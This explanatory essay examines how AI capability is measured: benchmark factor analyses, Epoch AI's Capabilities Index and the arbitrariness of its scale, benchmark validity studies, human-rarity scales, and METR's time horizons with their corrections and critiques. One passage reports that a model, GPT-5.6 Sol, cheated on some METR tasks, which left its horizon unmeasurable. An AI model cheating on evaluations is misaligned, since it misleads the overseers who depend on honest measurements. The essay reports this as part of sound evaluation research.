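David Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date. He used 19 models that all had scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science. He calculated the first principal component, the weighted total that captures as much of the variation as possible, and it accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only how far each model fell above or below the line. Date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark, but the first component still accounted for 77% of what remained. Something other than steady improvement over time therefore links the scores.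 It could still be model size, since developers release large and small models in the same month.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found an average correlation of 0.64 between models' scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard. The average fell to 0.48 after he adjusted for each model's number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). This drop probably understates the effect of scale, because two models with the same number of parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text.

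In a standard factor analysis of the same scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. Kearns regards this factor as partly a proxy for size. He proposed a statistical model in which size affects several abilities, and these abilities affect the scores along an S-shaped curve. In that model, two large factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the variance. This change seems to come mostly from the curve, because a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%.

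Kearns also checked how well the abilities he had identified predicted scores on tasks he had left out. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components. A gap at least this large would turn up about 64% of the time if the two methods were equally good, so the test doesn't show that either is better.

### Has the factor weakened?

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a decline over time in the share of benchmark variance that the first component accounts for. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, it accounted for 92% of the variance on his five benchmarks. Among seven released in the following six months, it accounted for 77%. For models from September 2024 onwards, he had only four benchmarks, and the share was 64%. He attributes the decline to specialisation, as some developers trained models for long chains of reasoning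 and others for programming.

The last figure is weak evidence because it rests on four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on four benchmarks in simulations to destroy any real pattern, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty, and a high figure is even more likely to arise by chance with only four models. A second factor did not stand out from shuffled data in any of his tests.

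Higher scores could also explain the drop from 92% to 77%. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between those periods, which left less room for models to differ. Correlations shrink when the range of scores narrows, as they do among workers whom an employer has already selected with a test.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he infers that models gain in some skills at the expense of others. But the subtraction alone would produce nearly the same average. His five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so each model's five leftovers must add up to about zero, and five equally variable numbers that always sum to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. Models may well be specialising, but these correlations aren't good evidence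 for it.

### How the index works

Epoch AI built its index because benchmarks stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. Two strong models may both score nearly 100% on an easy benchmark, and two weak models may both score 0% on a hard one, even if one is much better than the other. Also, few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations.

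They assumed that each model *m* has a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D*, both on one scale. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope *a*, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Apart from the slope, this is the earlier model, in which Ann's and Ben's chances of solving a problem depended only on ability minus difficulty. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores. It uses no information about a model's size or release date.

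In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, ARC-AGI and a machine-learning test called WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. For a model with a capability of 150, *a*(*C* − *D*) on ARC-AGI is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966. Since e^(−0.966) is about 0.38, the model's expected score is 1/1.38, or 72%. Its expected score on WeirdML is 59%. ARC-AGI's steeper slope separates models near its difficulty more sharply, so a model needs to gain only about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on it, compared with 35 points on WeirdML.

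The formula can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. On the first, model A scores 50% and model B scores 73%, which puts B about 10 points ahead. On the second, B scores 27% and model C scores 73%, which puts C about 20 points ahead of B. C should then be about 30 points ahead of A and should score about 95% on the first benchmark. If it scores 75% instead, one capability number per model can't explain all the results. Mach's mass ratios and the fitness of Lenski's bacteria had to pass the same kind of check.

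### Two reference models

The scores do not determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty leaves *C* − *D* unchanged. Multiplying them all by 10 makes *C* − *D* ten times as large, but dividing every slope by 10 cancels this. The model in the example would then have a capability of 1,500, and ARC-AGI would have a difficulty of 1,454 and a slope of 0.021. The expected score would still be 72%, since 0.021 × 46 = 0.966.

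Someone therefore has to choose where the scale starts and how large one point is. Ho and colleagues gave an easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. This is much like the Celsius scale, which sets the freezing point of water at 0 and the boiling point at 100.

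As with temperatures in Celsius, ratios between scores aren't meaningful, because they change with the choice of scale. GPT-5's score is 1.66 times GPT-4's on the first scale and 1.19 times on the second. The two reference models have no margin of error because their scores are set by definition. Every other model's margin of error describes the uncertainty in its position relative to those two.

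Epoch AI's table of models released up to September 2025 includes these readings and scores on two mathematics benchmarks. The Mock AIME consists of practice problems for an American school competition, and FrontierMath is much harder.

| Model | Index | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 1% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 7% | 1% |
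| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long reasoning | 139.2 | 58% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, long reasoning | 142.5 | 78% | 10% |
| o3, high effort | 144.3 | 84% | 10% |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 84% | 12% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 150.0 | 87% | 25% |

The readings of 130 and 150 still hold because they define the scale. The table has no readings for 2026 models, so it can't show where the leading models now stand. A model's reading also depends on how much the model may reason before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its long reasoning had an index of only 138.1 and scored 36% on the Mock AIME.

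### What one number predicts, and what it misses

Ho and colleagues compared the scores their formula gave with the actual scores. The formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the formula's accuracy, because it was fitted to the same scores.

A better check used a measure from outside the index, METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between the index and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models with both measures, and kept the rest to test the fit. The index accounted for 85% of the variance. Most individual benchmarks accounted for less, with a median of 62% among the 18 with enough data. The agreement shows that the index captures something broader than the peculiarities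 of one test. But newer and larger models do better on both measures, so the agreement doesn't show that the measures reflect one underlying ability.

Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies train for different strengths.

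In Epoch AI's table, Falcon-180B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B have almost the same index, 114.0 and 113.6. Falcon is a general language model from 2023, and Qwen is a much smaller one built for programming. On a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, Falcon scored 54% and Qwen scored 84%. A reader could not have predicted that 30-point difference from the index alone.

Haznitrama and colleagues found another possible dimension when they gave ten models tests that psychologists use on people. Scores on a picture version of Raven's matrices correlated 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, but only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. The first correlation comes from just six models, so it could easily change with more data. Still, the results suggest that visual puzzles test something the usual benchmarks mostly don't.

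The index can still be useful. Physical fitness has several parts too, yet we can use a single fitness score to predict who will probably win a race. The index is least reliable for a specialised model, or for a task unlike those in the benchmarks.

### No natural vertical axis

People often plot the index against time to see whether AI progress is speeding up. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This trend is meaningful only if equal distances on the scale represent equal amounts of capability.

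*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the distances between models' scores aren't meaningful, partly because they come from the logistic curve. Under this curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on any benchmark counts as half as large as a rise from 50% to 88%. No experiment showed that the second gain is twice the first, and other S-shaped curves fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently. IQ points have the same weakness. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the data would determine only the order of the models.

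There is an even simpler way to see the problem, which keeps the logistic curve and every prediction. Give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a capability of 1 and double the number for every 10 points on Epoch AI's scale:

| | Epoch AI's scale | Doubling scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 1 |
| A model halfway to GPT-5 | 140 | 2 |
| Difficulty of ARC-AGI | 145.4 | 2.91 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 4 |

With the new numbers, the formula becomes 1/(1 + (*D*/*C*)^*k*), where *k* is 14.4 times the old slope, or about 3.03 for ARC-AGI. GPT-5's expected score is 1/(1 + (2.91/4)^3.03), which is still 72%. But on the new scale the frontier grows exponentially instead of linearly, and GPT-5 is four times as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kelvin's two temperature scales differed in the same way. Thermodynamics gave him a reason to choose between them, but no theory of intelligence yet gives us a reason to choose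 between the two capability scales.

According to the essay, games come closer to having a natural scale. Chess players' strengths can be expressed as odds, so doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any given opponent. This works because being good at chess mostly means winning at chess. But if one AI model beats another in 999 out of 1,000 programming contests, we still wouldn't say it is a thousand times better at programming.

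The choice of curve matters less for the broad picture than this may suggest, since the index correlates about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, according to the essay. A more serious concern it raises is that benchmark makers design new tests to separate the models of the day. If progress slows but each new benchmark separates models over a narrower range than the last, scores could keep rising at the old pace. The fitted slopes should reveal this, but only if the logistic curve is right for every benchmark.

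### Do the benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

An index can't be more valid than the tests that go into it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers justify their benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts read the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models.

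About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" often are. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used error margins or statistical tests when comparing models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Two experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately often, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

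Bean and colleagues use the AIME to show how a convenient source of test questions can mislead. Students sit this competition without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on the AIME and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

A benchmark may be sound even if its paper lacks evidence for it, so researchers also have to examine the scores. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined scores from 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They followed a method that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske devised for psychological tests in 1959, which resembles Cronbach and Meehl's argument about test X. Two tests of the same trait should agree closely, even if they use different formats, and tests of different traits should agree less. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. They set aside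 four on which nearly all the models did similarly well or badly and four with formatting problems, then compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

Scores on reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with scores on knowledge benchmarks as they did with each other. The same was true of answers to individual questions. Desai and colleagues tested whether they could predict a model's answers better by giving it a separate ability for each of two benchmarks instead of one for both. Separate abilities raised their measure of accuracy, which has a maximum of 1, by only 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge one.

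This doesn't prove they are the same ability. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and in the invented example of chemistry and programming, differences in size alone were enough to hide the fact that the two skills were unrelated. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the general factor before making these comparisons.

By contrast, safety benchmarks with the same purpose often ranked the models quite differently, and some pairs gave directly conflicting rankings. This may be because words like "bias" cover several things. But models that scored well at refusing harmful requests clearly tended to do badly on tests that penalize refusing harmless ones.

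In a joint analysis, using the same scoring method predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as testing the same concept. Benchmarks in which another AI model grades free-form answers agreed especially closely with each other.

The most worrying case is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The average correlation between BBQ accuracy and reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than that between BBQ accuracy and other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ as their only measure of bias, so a new model could appear less biased just because it reasons better.

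### Scales set by people

José Hernández-Orallo, a researcher on AI evaluation, and his colleagues want a reference point that does not shift with each new generation of models. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the whole world's population. An AI system would get a level on each of 18 scales instead of one number. The scales include attention, reasoning and several kinds of knowledge.

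The levels express how rare success is among people. If a fraction *p* of the world's population can solve a problem, the problem's level is −log_*B*(*p*), where *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a problem that one person in 10 can solve is at level 1, and a problem that one person in 1,000 can solve is at level 3. A system at level 3 in reasoning would solve problems that 999 out of 1,000 people cannot.

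No one has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate how one would perform. They collected questions with known success rates from school surveys and reasoning tests. They gave the model each question, its success rate and a description of the people who took the test, then asked what the rate would be for humanity as a whole, allowing for age, schooling, language and health.

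To check the method, they had language models estimate a whole sample's success rates from those of one subgroup, such as its younger members. On a set of reasoning questions, the estimates were off by 3 or 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's own rates. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The estimates there correlated only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, which was worse than the 0.83 or so for the subgroups' unadjusted rates. TIMSS covers dozens of countries, so it is the closer of the two tests to the task of estimating success rates for the world's population.

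The original scales all had an assumed base of 10, so Romero and colleagues used their estimates to calculate what the bases should be. They got about 32 for handling large volumes of material, 5.1 for knowledge and roughly 1 for comprehension. By these figures, about one person in 33,000 would manage a volume problem at level 3, compared with about one in 130 for a knowledge problem at the same level. A base of 1 means that higher levels of comprehension are no harder for people than lower ones, so that scale needs new questions before it can measure much.

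They compare their plan with choosing the average human foot as a unit and then measuring other things with it. The comparison is a little too generous, because two feet are twice as long as one whichever foot we choose, but rarity doesn't add up to ability in this way. If a tenth as many people can solve a problem, we don't know that it needs any fixed amount of extra reasoning.

A common scale for people and AI systems also requires roughly the same tasks to be hard for both. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that this is often the case, at least for simple tasks such as addition and anagrams. But when Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models, only two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had a pattern of difficulty close to that of people. People found Raven's matrices much easier as pictures than as strings of symbols, while the pictures were generally harder for the models.

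Human performance also changes over time. If all Dutch recruits' scores on Raven's matrices rose by the same 20 points between 1952 and 1982, about one in 25 recruits in 1982 could match a performance that only one in 1,000 had reached in 1952. On a scale with a base of 10, the same problems would have fallen from level 3 to level 1.4, and an AI system that solved them would have fallen too, even though its abilities had not changed.

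## Task length as a measure of AI ability: METR's time horizon

Evaluators can measure a problem's difficulty by how long it takes people to solve, rather than by how many people can solve it. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and estimates the task length at which each model should succeed half the time. It calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. Like the definitions Bridgman advocated, this one describes a procedure, and it doesn't refer to intelligence.

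### From human times to a horizon

The version METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as completing one word of code, take people a few seconds, and none takes more than 30 hours. A computer can check every answer.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it hires have about five years of relevant experience on average. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act, for example by running code. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task's human time is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For the 29% of tasks with too few valid times or none, METR uses an expert's figure instead, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026)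 explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

Each agent then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same logistic curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The difference is that Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the scores, while METR uses the logarithm of human time.

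Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which the agent should succeed with any other probability *p*:

*t* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*).

Suppose *h* is 120 minutes and *b* is 0.6. For a success rate of 80%, 1/*p* − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25^(1/0.6) is about 0.1, so the agent's 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. The same curve predicts success on 60% of one-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks.

For a success rate of 99%, the formula gives a horizon of about three seconds, but METR doesn't report horizons at that level. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, explained in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks of each length. He added that if 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

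### What the number does not mean

A time horizon is the amount of human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% chance of success. Kwa warned that it "is not the length of time AIs can work independently", and the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that people can safely hand over any task shorter than two hours, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

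A model with a two-hour horizon may have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for GPT-5.

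METR times people who know little about a task beforehand, and compares them to new hires or freelancers. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a computer can't score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of only running automatic checks.

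### A faster trend and a fitting error

METR introduced the measure in a March 2025 paper by Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, growing a little more than threefold each year.

In January 2026 METR added longer tasks to its test set and removed some flawed ones. With the revised set, recent growth in time horizons looked much faster. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revision, put it at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow down in 2026 or 2027.

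In early March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. Its software was supposed to find the values of *h* and *b* that fitted the results best, but it also penalised large values of *b*, which made every curve too shallow. The error matters most for strong models. If an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, a curve with a slope of 0.7 falls to 50% at about 7 hours, and one with a slope of 0.6 at about 10. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

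Even a 20% error is small compared with the stated uncertainty. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

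In a March 2026 note, METR tried other reasonable choices. Leaving out the tasks that anyone can find online reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR also altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this was better than its real performance, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks had kept the fitted curve shallow, and without them it dropped more steeply. A water thermometer has a similar fault just above freezing, where its reading falls as the water warms.

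### Running out of long tasks

An early objection was that METR had too few tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning. AI companies were training their models in these skills, and solving one or two more of the 14 tasks would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The essay argued that progress on these tasks need not extend to others, but it didn't accuse the companies of cheating.

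Kwa replied that METR had deliberately put quality before quantity, because good tasks and human timings are very expensive. He said the original set had been large enough but agreed that its size was becoming a problem. He also argued that the growth rate matters more than any single horizon. Task lengths in the set span a factor of about 10,000, or about 13.3 doublings. If the last measurement is twice what it should be, the true number of doublings is 12.3, so the doubling time is wrong by only about 8%.

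ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this argument in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons changed much more. Kwa's argument is weaker for estimates of recent acceleration, which depend on fewer doublings. His colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

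METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even the revised set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In June, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

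### How METR measures the strongest models now

METR's update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in its title that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

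Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so METR's longest horizons depend largely on expert judgement rather than measured times. In a March note, METR compared earlier estimates with measured times and concluded that about 80% were within a factor of four of the task's true length. If that also holds for longer tasks, a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out over many tasks, but a tendency to guess too high does not.

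METR also gives models work that needs judgement, and reports the results without converting them into hours. In one task, models designed tests of AI systems for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the staff found none of the designs useful. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar", while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

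A pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), used time to compare models in another way. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This method can compare very strong models without a set of week-long tasks. However, the figure comes from one task, and it measures how much a model helps a person rather than what it can do alone.

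### Minutes as a unit of difficulty

In *The "Length" of "Horizons"* (Scholl, 2025), Adam Scholl doubts that difficulty can be measured in units of time. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to say that Amundsen's achievement was three fifths as hard. Tasks can be hard because they need physical effort, calculation, persuasion or a new idea, and Scholl sees no reason to expect one scale to fit all of these.

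Comparing two great achievements is an extreme case, and METR claims much less. But we can test its minutes as we would a physical unit, starting with whether the result depends on who does the measuring. If everyone METR hired had worked twice as fast on every task, all horizons would be half as long and the doubling time would be the same, which would be as harmless as changing from feet to metres. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would lengthen them by 28% to 47%, because a task that someone gives up on after six hours may well take longer than six.

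Expertise doesn't speed people up equally on every task, though. A programmer who knows a piece of software might take ten minutes to fix a bug that takes a newcomer two hours, but would be no quicker at simple arithmetic. Timing experts instead of newcomers could therefore change both which tasks count as long and the doubling time. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

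Lengths and masses also add up, whereas METR doesn't count two one-hour tasks as a two-hour task, even though they take a person two hours. It treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share them out. A task that counts as long is more like repairing a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

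Two one-hour tasks and one two-hour task aren't equally difficult under the fitted curve either. The agent in the example, with a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6, has a 60% chance of completing a one-hour task. Its chance of completing two of them is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% if its successes are independent, compared with a predicted 50% for a single two-hour task.

If an agent ran the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, completing two one-hour tasks would be as hard as completing one two-hour task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task would have a 71% chance on each one-hour task and a 50% chance of completing both. On this assumption, Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, would have an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours. METR's estimate was little more than one hour. This gap doesn't prove that the risk changes during a task, because success rates would also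 fall more gradually with task length if the agent always completed some tasks and never completed others.

Nguyen and Fithian asked whether difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles, as METR's formula assumes. They used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how hard each task was for AI, and compared this with how long the task took people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

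De Luc's thermometers had the same defect, because their liquids expanded unevenly between the fixed points. On all 12 of their measures, Nguyen and Fithian's correction predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's straight line did. They warn that tasks longer than the current ones could bring new flat or steep stretches that nobody can foresee.

Time horizons differ most between kinds of task. METR's follow-up work found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models are bad at interpreting images. Kwa adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee was only about two minutes. How long people took to answer questions about videos hardly predicted which ones the models would get right. OpenAI found no relation between the price of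 jobs in a set of freelance programming work, which should roughly reflect the hours they take, and a model's success at them. Kwa said he still didn't know why the two were unrelated.

Thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed by some degrees, and physicists eventually learned how to correct for the differences, but nobody has a formula for converting a time horizon for software tasks into one for making coffee. A time horizon is more like the fitness of Lenski's bacteria, which applies only to the broth in which he measured it.

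### Forecasting without a single ability

Scholl accepts that the measure could still be useful for forecasting, since even an odd proxy, such as Raven's matrices, sometimes correlates well with what people care about. But he compares predicting world-changing AI from METR's tasks to predicting the Moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. He also suspects that all such tests are biased, because companies can easily train models on any task that a computer can check, and the hardest problems are often ones where nobody knows in advance what a solution looks like.

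In the comments, one reader answered that METR had found a robust trend, which can be informative without a theory behind it. One co-author objected that a critic had understated how METR's paper checked its results against more realistic tasks. The critic conceded part of the point but still thought the checks were too narrow to show when AI will transform the world. In another reply, a commenter addressed Scholl's question of whether anyone could describe Isaac Newton's talent as a long time horizon. Working memory limits what people can do, the commenter noted, but it might tell us very little about aliens who had far more of it. A measure that is useless for comparing people might therefore work for AI. This seems right, but it gives no reason to think that METR's measure does.

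The forecasts have a mixed record. In January 2026 Cotra, who later joined METR, used the trend to predict the longest horizon at the end of the year. The pace since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. She guessed 24, in case progress had sped up, and gave about a one in five chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, is roughly at the top of her range, although it was measured on a different set of tasks.

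METR's original paper extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. A 40-hour horizon is two doublings short of that, which would take about seven months at the recent pace. Extrapolating the trend correctly predicted that horizons would keep growing exponentially, and dismissing it for lack of a theory would have led to a worse forecast. But the trend gave no indication that the doubling time would halve, and the predicted slowdown hasn't come yet.

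A forecast based on METR's trend is much safer for software tasks with checkable answers than for an ordinary day's work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from Google and OpenAI on tasks their employees gave to models. By Faisal's account of his figures, models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam estimated that the same models' horizons on METR's scale would be 41 and 33 times as long. He based these estimates on the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so errors in the conversion may account for some of the gap. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

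None of this requires the horizon to measure one underlying ability. The best evidence that it does comes from Nguyen and Fithian, who also estimated a single ability for each AI model directly from its results, without expressing it in minutes. Once rescaled, these abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons. One number per model therefore summarises the results on METR's tasks well, and expressing it in minutes mainly makes it easier to understand. But nearly all these tasks involve software, and a person can be an excellent programmer without being good at much else.

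METR has found that time horizons grow exponentially on other kinds of task too. This might reflect a common ability, or it might reflect companies improving many separate abilities at the same time, as with the chemistry and programming scores of small and large models. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training a model further on only one kind of task and checking whether its horizon grows on the others.
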